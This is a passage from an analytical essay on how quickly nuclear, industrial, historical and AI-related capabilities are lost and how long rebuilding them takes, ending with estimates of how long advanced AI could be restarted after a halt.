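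Recovering the ability to make pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, has taken much longer. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made them until 1989, when production stopped some months after federal agents raided the plant over suspected environmental crimes. Production there never restarted. Los Alamos took over on a small scale and in 2007 delivered the first new pit that the government accepted for the stockpile, eighteen years after Rocky Flats stopped. Los Alamos made about thirty before it stopped too. The first pit of the type now in production passed inspection in October 2024.

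Congress had ordered the NNSA to make at least 30 plutonium pits a year by 2026. In early 2024 Los Alamos was aiming for 2028, according to *Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs* (Ambrose, 2024). A Los Alamos National Laboratory staff profile gives the goal as 2030. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the NNSA had no complete cost estimate for its planned 80 pits a year, and identified $18 billion to $24 billion in potential spending.

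Most of that money is for buildings and equipment, and nobody has worked out how much of the delay comes from lost skill. For much of the period the government did not urgently want new pits, and it changed its plans several times. The country also had not lost plutonium work altogether, because Los Alamos had made pits for its own test devices during the Cold War. The case is therefore better evidence of how long rebuilding takes in general than of the role of tacit knowledge. Rebuilding has taken decades even for a rich country with detailed records and a working plutonium laboratory.

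The rest of the programme is slow too. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, writes in Roberts's collection that Cold War teams took about three years from full-scale engineering to the first finished weapon, while refurbishing an existing type now takes ten to twelve. He warns that the comparison is uneven because the complex had far more factories then. Jill Hruby, who ran the NNSA in 2024, said that the country had allowed its production capacity to "atrophy".

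### A reply from inside Los Alamos

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argues that nuclear weapons skills are spread across many specialisms rather than held by a few dozen designers, so a retirement removes only one part of them. The working relations between specialists were more fragile. Some broke down after the Cold War, but staff rebuilt them when they had a new weapon design to work on together. Staff also developed skills that earlier designers had not needed, especially in monitoring weapons as they age and judging which changes matter.

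If Sims is right, the fall from fifty test veterans to a dozen overstates what the country lost, because most of the relevant people were never counted. His account also fits the evidence on production reasonably well. After the specialists who made Fogbank were gone, people in neighbouring fields were able to recover their knowledge, though this depended on those fields still existing. Maintaining old weapons also takes somewhat different skills from creating new ones, and only the skills for creating them would help somebody rebuild an arsenal from nothing.

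High staff turnover could still weaken such a system. Los Alamos added 5,000 people in the five years to 2024, and Livermore added more than 3,000. The director of Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts, told the meeting Ambrose covered that people there were leaving disproportionately between their third and seventh years. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees thought a designer needed five years to become useful, so if design staff left on the same schedule, many would leave around the time they became useful.

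### Who benefits from the warnings

Laboratory staff supply much of this evidence, and their jobs depend on the answer. In the 1980s the laboratories insisted that they could not vouch for ageing weapons without tests. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, brought their directors to Washington to argue the point against three independent physicists. All ten attendees Gusterson interviewed said the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without testing if the laboratories received the same resources as before. Gusterson writes that the laboratories had completely reversed their position within a decade.

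A weapons laboratory's claims about its own skills are weak evidence on their own, because its budget benefits either way. Saying the skills are intact helps justify the money already spent, and saying they are being lost supports the case for more.

Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer and one of the three physicists, had proposed replacing old weapons with identical copies of tested designs, which would be cheaper and rely less on judgement. Fogbank is a problem for this plan, because making an identical copy turned out to require a skill that the factory had lost. But it does not support the laboratories' position either, since making the material regularly might have preserved the skill.

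Critics still dispute the need for some of the spending. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) accuses the NNSA of cutting corners on safety and avoiding financial oversight to fix a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. On the other side, *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired* (Arms Control Association, 2025) reports that when the agency fired and then rehired staff in February 2025, one of its managers warned that years of experience were being lost. The auditors' findings on Fogbank deserve more trust than these claims, because they describe something that had already happened and the auditors had no stake in the laboratories' funding.

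There is also some indirect evidence that outsiders think American skill has held up. During the November 2025 debate over resuming tests, the experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow with their own tests and use them to catch up on nuclear knowledge. That argument assumes the United States is still ahead. But part of its lead is data from more than a thousand tests, which would survive even if much of the skill were lost.

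### What a funded programme can say about a real halt

The American record is close to a best case for preserving nuclear weapons skills. The government spent billions of dollars a year on keeping the knowledge alive, and veterans of the tests worked beside their successors for two decades or more. But the country still lost the knowledge of how to make at least one material, Fogbank, within about twenty years. If the world stopped all nuclear weapons work, every specialism would lapse at the same time, as Fogbank production did, and few experts in related fields would be left to help recover it. A government that wanted this outcome would also try to dismantle the weapons institutions, as Ritchie proposes in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*.

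In one respect, however, the American task was harder than starting again, because the new Fogbank had to behave like the old. Nobody could explode a warhead to find out whether a substitute worked. A country that was rebuilding from nothing and wanted only a bomb could choose a simpler design that did not need Fogbank, and test it. It would not have to spend the $69 million that went into reproducing one particular weapon.

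The evidence on design is weaker than the evidence on production. Oak Ridge learned that it had lost a skill when it tried to make something and failed, but designers have had no comparable test of their skills since nuclear testing stopped in 1992. They told Gusterson that they had great confidence in the weapons because the experiments, the codes and their colleagues' opinions all agreed. However, colleagues who had all lost the same piece of judgement might also agree. The 34 years since testing stopped are also little more than one generation, and MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about a gap of two.

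## Have other technologies been lost, and how fast do skills fade?

Nobody has measured how much judgement American weapons designers have lost since 1992. Factories are easier to study, because managers record how many hours of work each ship or aircraft takes. The hours usually fall as a workforce gains experience. If they rise again after a slow period, the company may have lost some of that experience. Economists call this loss organisational forgetting, and its rate skill depreciation.

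### How quickly manufacturers lose experience

The best-known estimate of how fast skills fade comes from the American shipyards that built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) compared how much a yard's early and recent ships contributed to its current productivity, and found that experience faded rapidly. The physicist César Hidalgo, quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate at 15 to 25 percent a month. At 25 percent, a yard that stopped work for a year would keep about 3 percent of its experience.

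Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, applied their formula to the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984:

*E*ₜ = δ*E*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₁

Here *E* is the company's experience, counted in aircraft, and *q* is the number of aircraft it builds in a month. The retention factor, δ, is the share of experience the company keeps from one month to the next. Benkard estimated that δ was 0.96 for Lockheed.

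Suppose a company has experience worth 100 aircraft and closes its production line for a year. It keeps 0.96¹² of that experience, or about 61 aircraft. Benkard also estimated that the labour needed for each aircraft varies with *E*^−0.63, so the first one after the closure would take about 36 percent more work than the last one before it. If the line reopened at two aircraft a month, the company would still lose experience slightly faster than it gained it, and it would have to build more than four a month to get back to 100.

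Lockheed's output of the L-1011 swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. The 112th aircraft took only about a sixth of the labour of the first, but labour per aircraft then rose again, reaching a second peak in 1980, when production was recovering. Benkard attributes this to manufacturers laying people off in a slump and often being unable to get the same people back. Lockheed's union contract made this worse because it gave senior workers the right to move into better jobs, so one vacancy could put as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Experience building one version of the L-1011 also counted only about 70 percent as much towards building another with a shorter fuselage.

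Other economists have challenged both estimates. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used records from the National Archives to account for changes in what each yard was building. He found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had reported, and wrote that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3 to 6 percent a month and says an idle yard would therefore lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right only at the top of the range. At 3 percent a month, the yard would lose less than a third of its knowledge in a year.

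Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, reached a similar conclusion about aircraft. Two of them had worked on the costs of another airliner, the MD-80, as economists at McDonnell Douglas. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, explains that they could account for the MD-80's rising costs with parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands for parts from unfinished planes. They also found that costs at both McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed returned to normal soon after strikes. However, they had no figures for Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a substitute. Supervisors also kept working on the line during the strikes, so the quick recovery is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone left for years. Lockheed's rate of forgetting was probably lower than Benkard's 4 percent a month, but nobody has shown that it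 was zero.

How fast skills fade also depends on the kind of work. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services*, a study of seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm, found "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". At 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer, forgetting affected 16 percent of the quality gains from learning on the job, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, found sizable skill loss among ambulance workers, which suggests that staff turnover is not the only cause. Benkard suspected that forgetting matters most where the work is labour-intensive, individual workers do most of the learning and many of them leave.

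But these figures all measure efficiency, and a company can become very inefficient without losing the ability to make its product. If Lockheed had forgotten everything it learned on the production line, it would still have had its drawings and factory, and it would have been roughly back at its first L-1011, which flew but took about six times as much labour as the best one. Skill depreciation can therefore make rebuilding slower and more expensive long before a technology is lost. Fogbank was a different sort of loss, because the workers who followed the old process could not make a usable product.

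### Four technologies that people stopped making

Greek fire is probably the most famous lost weapon. It was a burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at their enemies from the 670s on. The emperors let very few people know how to make it, and in the tenth century Constantine VII instructed his son never to give it to foreigners. The historian Alex Roland, in *Secrecy, Technology, and War* (1992), argued that the Byzantines divided the knowledge so that an enemy who captured one part of the system would not learn the rest. The Bulgars captured 36 of the spraying devices and a stock of the liquid in 812, but there is no sign that they used them.

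Greek fire disappears from the historical record around the end of the twelfth century. The people who knew how to make it may have died without passing on the secret, but the Byzantine Empire had also lost territory, perhaps including its sources of crude oil. Early in this century, John Haldon, a historian of Byzantium, and colleagues built a device from the surviving descriptions, and it threw burning oil 10 to 15 metres. Nobody can confirm that they used the original mixture or mechanism. The original knowledge was lost, but armies later found other ways to throw fire, and modern flamethrowers are much more powerful.

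Smiths once forged Damascus steel blades, known for their rippled surface, from small ingots of Indian steel. The craft died out by about the early nineteenth century, and the smiths may not have known what it depended on. Michael Faraday analysed the steel but misidentified what made it special. The metallurgist John Verhoeven, working with the bladesmith Alfred Pendray, eventually reproduced the pattern. In *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades* (1998), they and William Dauksch traced it to tiny amounts of elements such as vanadium. They suggested that the old smiths had relied on ore that happened to contain these elements, and that their methods stopped working when the ore changed. By then, industrial steel was cheap and good, so there was little reason to recover the craft quickly.

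The basic recipe for Roman marine concrete survived, although it is also often described as a lost secret. In the first century BC, the Roman architect Vitruvius told builders to mix lime with volcanic ash from around the Bay of Naples, and medieval scribes kept copying his book. The builders mostly disappeared when the western empire stopped paying for great harbours. In the 1750s the English engineer John Smeaton used lime and Italian volcanic ash in the Eddystone lighthouse, and in the following century Portland cement, which hardens faster, took over most of the market. In 2004 a team of archaeologists and engineers followed Vitruvius's instructions to cast a large block in the harbour at Brindisi, and the concrete set.

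The recipe was incomplete. Marie Jackson and colleagues reported in 2017 that seawater slowly reacts with the volcanic ash and grows new minerals inside the concrete, which helps explain why the harbours have lasted. Linda Seymour and colleagues argued in *Hot mixing* (2023) that Roman builders also used quicklime, which Vitruvius does not describe for this purpose and which may have helped cracks seal themselves. Roman concrete was therefore abandoned and later replaced, and some of the skill was lost.

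NASA's F-1 engine is a more recent example. Five F-1s lifted each Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, and the last ones flew in 1973. NASA kept the blueprints, despite a popular story that it lost them. Lee Hutchinson reported for Ars Technica in 2013 that young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had taken a stored engine apart and found differences from the drawings. Welders and fitters had built each engine by hand and made small adjustments that nobody wrote down. The team scanned the parts, and in January 2013 it fired the gas generator, one of the engine's major components. NASA had abandoned the engine rather than forgotten it, and it never needed to build a complete new one, so we don't know how long that would have taken.

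### Small populations and the case of Tasmania

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks a group can lose skills simply because it has too few people. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), he imagines that in each generation everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most of them do worse, because the skill is difficult, but a few do better by luck or insight. A large group is more likely to include somebody who does better, and the next generation can then copy that person. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

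−α + β(ln *N* + 0.577)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much the copies vary, and *N* is the number of learners. If the result is negative, the skill declines. When α is five times β, a group needs about 83 learners to keep the skill steady. When α is seven times β, it needs about 616. Simple skills can therefore survive in a small group that steadily loses its difficult ones.

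Henrich applied this to the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, whom rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians numbered perhaps 4,000 and had about two dozen kinds of tools, while mainland groups had hundreds. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains at older Tasmanian sites, but both became scarce or disappeared between around 3,800 and 3,000 years ago. Henrich concluded that the population had become too small to maintain its more complicated skills.

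Many archaeologists disagree. Dwight Read replied in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the islanders' tools were adequate for the way they lived, and that differences between hunter-gatherer toolkits have more to do with the environment and how people get food. Krist Vaesen and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They pointed out that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, whereas Henrich's model has everyone copying the best person available. Some of the mainland tools may also have appeared only after Tasmania was cut off, in which case the Tasmanians never had them. They may have given up fish because seals and other game gave them more food for the same effort, and bone tools because a warmer climate reduced the need for sewn clothing.

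Some evidence from outside Tasmania supports Henrich. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific islands with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones. In a 2013 study by Maxime Derex and colleagues, groups of 2 to 16 people copied designs for arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and larger groups were better at keeping the complicated design. But the game is much simpler than a society, and Kline and Boyd's sample was only ten islands. Group size probably matters for difficult skills, but Tasmania is weak evidence for this because nobody can tell which tools people forgot and which they no longer wanted.

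The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better example, because they clearly lost skills they still needed. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or the spears they had used for fishing. Without these, they could not hunt caribou effectively. They went without for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and taught them how to make them again.

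Henrich's model does not include written records, which would make copying easier and so reduce the number of learners needed to maintain a skill. But *N* counts only the people learning that particular skill. Even a country of 300 million can have only a few dozen people learning to design nuclear weapons.

### Biological weapons programmes

Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), tested MacKenzie and Spinardi's kind of argument on biological weapons. Both interviewed scientists who had worked in the old state programmes to find out why governments with documents, money and trained staff had so often got disappointing results.

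One of their main cases is a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed more than sixty people, and the authorities later decided to move production to Stepnogorsk. The factory received the written procedures and experienced staff from existing facilities, but it still took roughly five years to reproduce what Sverdlovsk had already done. The procedures suited a plant with different equipment, and the experienced staff were too few to supply everything the documents left out, so the team had to work out much of the process again.

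Stepnogorsk is a harder test than the Soviet copy of the American atomic bomb, because its staff were in the same country as the original plant and could ask for help there. Their work was still much faster than starting from nothing.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts much of the blame on organisation. Soviet officials divided the work among sites and restricted what each could tell the others, so staff could not easily learn from mistakes elsewhere. In Iraq, a small group with little relevant experience worked under pressure for quick results, and had only crude weapons by the 1991 Gulf War. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some members with science degrees, but its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. Its leaders trusted only a small inner circle and valued loyalty over experience. By contrast, she thinks the American programme, which ran from 1943 to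 1969, benefited from having many kinds of specialist in one place for long enough to learn from one another.

If she is right, hiring a single expert would not be enough either. After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments worried that its weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. But a scientist who had spent a career on one stage of the work knew little about the other stages, and had relied on colleagues and technicians who would stay behind.

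The evidence has limits. There have been few such programmes, the participants were recalling secret work from decades earlier, and some projects failed partly because leaders changed their minds or inspectors arrived. Manufacturers have also since built some laboratory skills into equipment, such as the DNA-copying machine in Dennis's example.

### What the losses have in common

Most of these technologies depended on very few people towards the end. Secrecy kept the number small for Greek fire and biological weapons, while demand for the F-1 and Damascus steel was too low to justify training anyone new. The experienced people then left or died before others had learned from them. The Polar Inuit lost their skills even though they still needed them and didn't keep them secret, so a break in training can be enough by itself for a technology to be lost.

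Written instructions did not prevent such a break, but they made recovery easier. Smeaton had a recipe for marine concrete and could still buy the ash, whereas the researchers who revived Damascus steel had to work backwards from old blades. The speed of recovery also depended on whether anyone badly wanted the technology back. Greek fire and Damascus steel stayed lost for centuries or generations, but for most of that time no government was spending heavily to recover them, so they are weak evidence of how long a determined effort would take.

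These examples are also a biased sample. Historians can list only the lost technologies that left behind an object or a description, and later engineers have the best chance of recovering those.

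## What does it take to build advanced AI, and which parts last?

Damascus steel probably disappeared because the ore changed, and Fogbank because its makers had never noticed what made their process work. Advanced AI needs more ingredients than either: ideas, code, data, weights, chips, power, buildings, and people in working organisations. Most of the ideas and all of the code, data and weights can be stored in files, which cost almost nothing to copy. But somebody has to manufacture and maintain the equipment and train the people.

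### Ideas and code

Published ideas last the longest. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, is about fifteen pages long, and nobody could now collect every copy. Companies publish less about their newest methods, so far fewer people know some recent ideas.

Code is just as easy to copy, but it needs a programming language, other people's software and a suitable machine to run. These all keep changing, so an old program can stop working even if nobody has touched it. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2022), Ana Trisovic and colleagues re-ran more than 9,000 files of statistical code that researchers had deposited at Harvard. At first 74 percent failed, and 56 percent still failed after the team automatically corrected some common errors. João Felipe Pimentel and colleagues (2019) tried to run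 about 860,000 notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) from the code-sharing website GitHub. Only 24 percent ran to the end, and 4 percent gave the same results as before.

Those figures probably overstate the problem. An automatic test fails when a piece of software is missing, whereas a programmer would go and find it. And if all software development stopped, the changes that break old code would mostly stop too. A laboratory that kept its machines and code together could use them until the hardware failed.

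Programmers have recovered an AI program after both its code and its computer were lost. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, at MIT in the 1960s. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) report that a printout was found among his papers in 2021, when nobody had seen the original program for at least 50 years. Text-recognition software could not handle the faded ink and odd abbreviations, so two of the team retyped most of the roughly 2,600 lines by hand. Some functions were missing, including one called LETTER. The team worked out from the surrounding code what LETTER must have done and wrote a replacement. The program then crashed until they found a single-character error. ELIZA ran again on 21 December 2024.

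The team that restored ELIZA was lucky that another enthusiast had already written software that imitates the IBM 7094, the computer ELIZA ran on, and that one team member had worked for years with the obscure programming tools Weizenbaum used. The software for training a modern model, including everything it depends on, runs to millions of lines, so retyping it from paper would be impractical.

But people needed the printout only to recover Weizenbaum's own version of ELIZA. His 1966 article explained how ELIZA worked and included its script of replies, though not the program, and that was enough to rebuild the technology. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the company BBN, read about ELIZA and wrote a near-copy in another language, Lisp. Cosell's version spread so widely that for fifty years people believed the original had been in Lisp too.

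GitHub has tried to preserve code for much longer. For its Arctic Code Vault, it copied the public projects that were active or popular on 2 February 2020, about 21 terabytes. In July 2020 its partners put the copy, on 186 reels of film, in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard. The film is supposed to last up to a thousand years, and the archive includes a guide for readers who may not know what software is. The archive would preserve the main open-source tools for training neural networks as they stood in early 2020, but GitHub left out compiled files larger than 100 kilobytes, which rules out the weights of any useful language model. The snapshot is also older than GPT-3, and anyone who relied on it would still have nearly seven years of work to catch up on.

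### Data and weights

The text for training a language model can fit on a few large hard disks. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released FineWeb, a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens that takes up 44 terabytes. The text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying web pages since 2008.

The live web is much less durable. The Pew Research Center reported in *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) that 38 percent of pages that existed in 2013 were gone ten years later. This matters most for datasets that store links rather than the content itself. LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators, was a list of nearly six billion captioned links to pictures, so fewer of its links worked each time somebody took a picture down. Its publisher withdrew the whole list in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to child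 abuse images in it, and issued a cleaned version the following August.

Data owners can also refuse access. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that within about a year, websites had closed off more than 28 percent of the text from the best-maintained sources in C4, a widely used web dataset. Such refusals make the data harder to collect but do not erase existing copies.

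Lawsuits sometimes lead AI companies to delete data. When Anthropic settled a case with authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded. Companies also delete data for their own reasons. *Business Insider* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3, and that the employees who gathered them had left. Nobody can now repeat that training run exactly. But the books survive, and a company can buy and scan them, as Anthropic did with millions of printed volumes. Private material, such as the practice tasks and human ratings that developers use late in training, would be harder to replace because it may exist only on one company's servers.

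Weights are smaller still. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single disk. A disk may fail within a decade, so someone has to keep making copies. Open weights are already on many computers, but only a few companies have the weights of the leading closed models.

### How long AI chips last

Heat and electric current slowly damage chips and the components around them. One of the longest public records comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 on graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that most AI uses. Of the 19,319 units that *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses, 22 percent failed, 1,127 by losing their connection to the rest of the machine and 3,093 through memory errors that the hardware could not correct. Units at the top of a cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event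 Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links both kinds of failure to bad resistors on the circuit boards, which may have caused much of the trouble. Over nearly seven years, an average of a little over 3 percent of the units failed each year. The yearly failure rate among units still running was probably closer to 4 percent, since their number shrank over time and some had arrived late as replacements.

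Newer chips run hotter, and Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites an annual failure rate of 9 percent from Meta's work on its Llama models. That figure seems to come from a 54-day training run on 16,384 GPUs, which GPU and memory faults interrupted 220 times. Counting each interruption as one failed chip gives an annual rate of about 9 percent. But an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that a chip has permanently failed, so 9 percent is probably too high.

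In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied errors on 1,168 Nvidia GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. Many serious errors were temporary, and staff could clear them by resetting a chip or restarting its computer, though one restart took 23 hours. Each computer was available 99.5 percent of the time. Even so, the researchers estimated that a large system would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity, because one fault can stop a job that is using many chips at once.

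When some investors say AI chips last only two or three years, they mostly mean how long the chips stay profitable. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a working chip becomes uneconomical once a newer one does several times as much with the same electricity. If nobody made newer chips, owners would have good reason to keep the old ones running. Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software and AI, collects some evidence that they could. Google has said it has eight-year-old AI chips in constant use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. These companies benefit from making their equipment look durable, but customers can still rent A100s, so a life of six years is clearly possible.

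### Why so few companies can make them

The chips that exist today could last for years, but very few companies could make more. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all the fast stacked memory that goes with them. These companies depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*

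An EUV machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, heating the tin to about 200,000 degrees so that it emits extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors that take months to produce then focus the light. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* reports that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML, the manufacturer, relies on 5,100 suppliers. No one person or company knows how to make an entire machine. Canon and Nikon, both experienced lithography companies, never managed to build a commercial one.

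Making chips also takes skill that doesn't come with the machines. Intel used to open new factories under a rule called Copy Exactly, which told staff to reproduce everything at the original plant that might affect the process. The rule makes sense only if the engineers don't fully know which details matter, like the laser builders who copied one another's short electrical lead. When TSMC built a factory in Arizona, it postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, blamed a shortage of skilled workers and sent experienced technicians over from Taiwan. The share of the factory's chips that were usable was later as high as at TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so moving experienced people did transfer the skill.

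### China's attempt to copy the machines

China's effort to make advanced chips is probably the closest real-world substitute for an experiment in which the world forgets how to make them, because a rich country with excellent engineers is trying to acquire the skill while those who have it try to stop it.

China has never been able to buy an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen that completed a prototype early in 2025. The prototype fills most of a factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, built it with parts from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while cameras film their desks. Two people who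 knew the project said copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

China's government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. AI Futures Project expects large-scale commercial production much later. The industry took 23 years to get from a research consortium in 1997 to mass production in 2020. If China's serious work began between 2015 and 2021, the same pace would bring mass production between 2038 and 2044. The forecast also compares the prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which gives 2037 to 2039. These dates are rough because ASML is the only precedent and China can skip some dead ends, such as ASML's early attempt to use xenon instead of tin.

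China has got further with immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that prints through a thin layer of water. These can make fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times. Until now China has done this with imported equipment. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's much-publicised 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines that the country stockpiled before export restrictions took effect.

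In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that a Chinese state-owned company had started making these machines, with about five planned for 2026 and twenty for 2027. ASML ships roughly 130 a year. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) adds that many critical parts still come from Japan and that the first machines are for testing rather than volume production. An earlier Chinese prototype resembled an ASML model from 2008.

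Other steps have been easier to learn. Chinese companies supply more than 40 percent of the equipment that Chinese factories buy for etching circuits and depositing thin films, compared with 18 percent for lithography, and most of that is for less advanced work. The research group Epoch AI identifies memory as the tightest limit on Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory. The shortage also limits the data centers China can build. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a November 2026 report from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project, puts one of the country's largest AI sites at about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

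It is hard to say how much of China's delay comes from missing skill, because export controls also deny it parts that a rebuilding world could order freely. But some of those parts, especially the mirrors, are scarce because so few people can make them. China can also hire veterans and buy second-hand machines, advantages that would disappear after a long halt.

### Power, buildings and people

Buildings are a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and its *Huawei Horinger* shows a similar pace in China, about two years per building. Pumps, batteries and generators wear out, but many other industries use them, so manufacturers would keep making them. Developers may have to wait years for a grid connection, though after a halt the electricity AI now uses would be available for other uses, and a government could redirect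 it.

People are harder to replace because a leading developer needs specialists who know how to work together, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found with biological weapons programs. These specialists take years to train and start to disperse as soon as the work stops.

| Ingredient | Where it is kept | Cost of another copy | How it decays | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Papers, textbooks, courses | Almost nothing | Very slowly | Anyone, except for unpublished methods |
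| Code | Files on many computers | Almost nothing | Stops running as other software and machines change, but programmers can often repair it | Anyone for open tools; each developer for its own |
| Data | Web archives, libraries, company servers | A few disks for a large public collection | Pages vanish; owners delete or withdraw material | Anyone for public collections; single companies for private ones |
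| Weights | Files | One or a few disks | Disks fail unless somebody makes new copies | Anyone for open-weight models; a handful of companies for the leading closed ones |
| Chips | Data centres | A share of a factory costing billions | Perhaps 4 to 9 percent fail each year, and more as they age | Many owners, but one dominant manufacturer and one maker of EUV machines |
| Power and buildings | On site | About two years of construction | Over decades, with maintenance | Many companies and governments |
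| People in working organisations | Skills and shared routines | Years of training | People forget, change jobs and retire | A small number of companies |

### If the work stopped today

Suppose that all chip production and all AI research stopped at the end of 2026, and that a well-funded group tried to start again later. The example needs some assumptions:

- Nobody destroys files, chips or factories, and archivists keep copying the files.
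- The world starts with AI chips equal to 40 million H100s, the Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit. The number is a guess, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce the equivalent of 23 million in 2026.
- Owners keep using the chips, and between 4 and 9 percent of those still working fail for good each year.
- The group gets no help from surviving AI models. This is unrealistic, and such help would probably shorten every estimate below.

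At those rates, the equivalent of 25 to 33 million H100s would still work after five years, 6 to 18 million after twenty, and 0.4 to 5 million after fifty. The later figures are probably too high, because chips and their circuit boards would fail faster as they aged.

Training a large model takes far fewer chips than already exist. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its records to use more than 10²⁶ calculations. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 29,000 of them could do that many in 100 days. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. A model as large as today's largest might take ten times as much computing or more, but the surviving chips could still supply it for a long time.

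**After five years**, the rebuild time would depend mainly on people. The group would have plenty of chips, the published papers, working code and most of the data. Most of the specialists would still be of working age, but they would be out of practice and in other jobs. A reasonable guess is that they could train a model like today's within a year or two. Restarting the chip factories would take longer. At the rate of forgetting that Benkard estimated for Lockheed, which later economists thought too high, a factory would have lost about nine-tenths of its production experience.

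**After twenty years**, an engineer who was 40 at the halt would be 60. If ageing had left only a tenth of the lower figure for chips, the remaining 600,000 H100-equivalents would still be about twenty times what the Grok-3 calculation requires. The group would have to keep old hardware running and relearn the work from the records and some veterans, which might take several years. Making new advanced chips might take a decade or more, given that the United States took eighteen years to make an acceptable plutonium pit again.

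After fifty years, almost nobody with experience would still be working, and most chips that had been in use would probably have failed. A few museums or warehouses might have enough working chips to run an old model, but a new frontier model would need new ones, so the rebuild time would depend on how quickly chip-making could be restored. EUV lithography originally took 23 years to develop. People trying again would have the patents, some old machines to take apart and the knowledge that the method works, but the network of suppliers would be gone. Fifteen to twenty-five years seems a fair guess for the rebuild.

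The group could save time by building a less advanced model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on chips that TSMC made without EUV machines, so the older DUV technology would be enough for a model of that kind.

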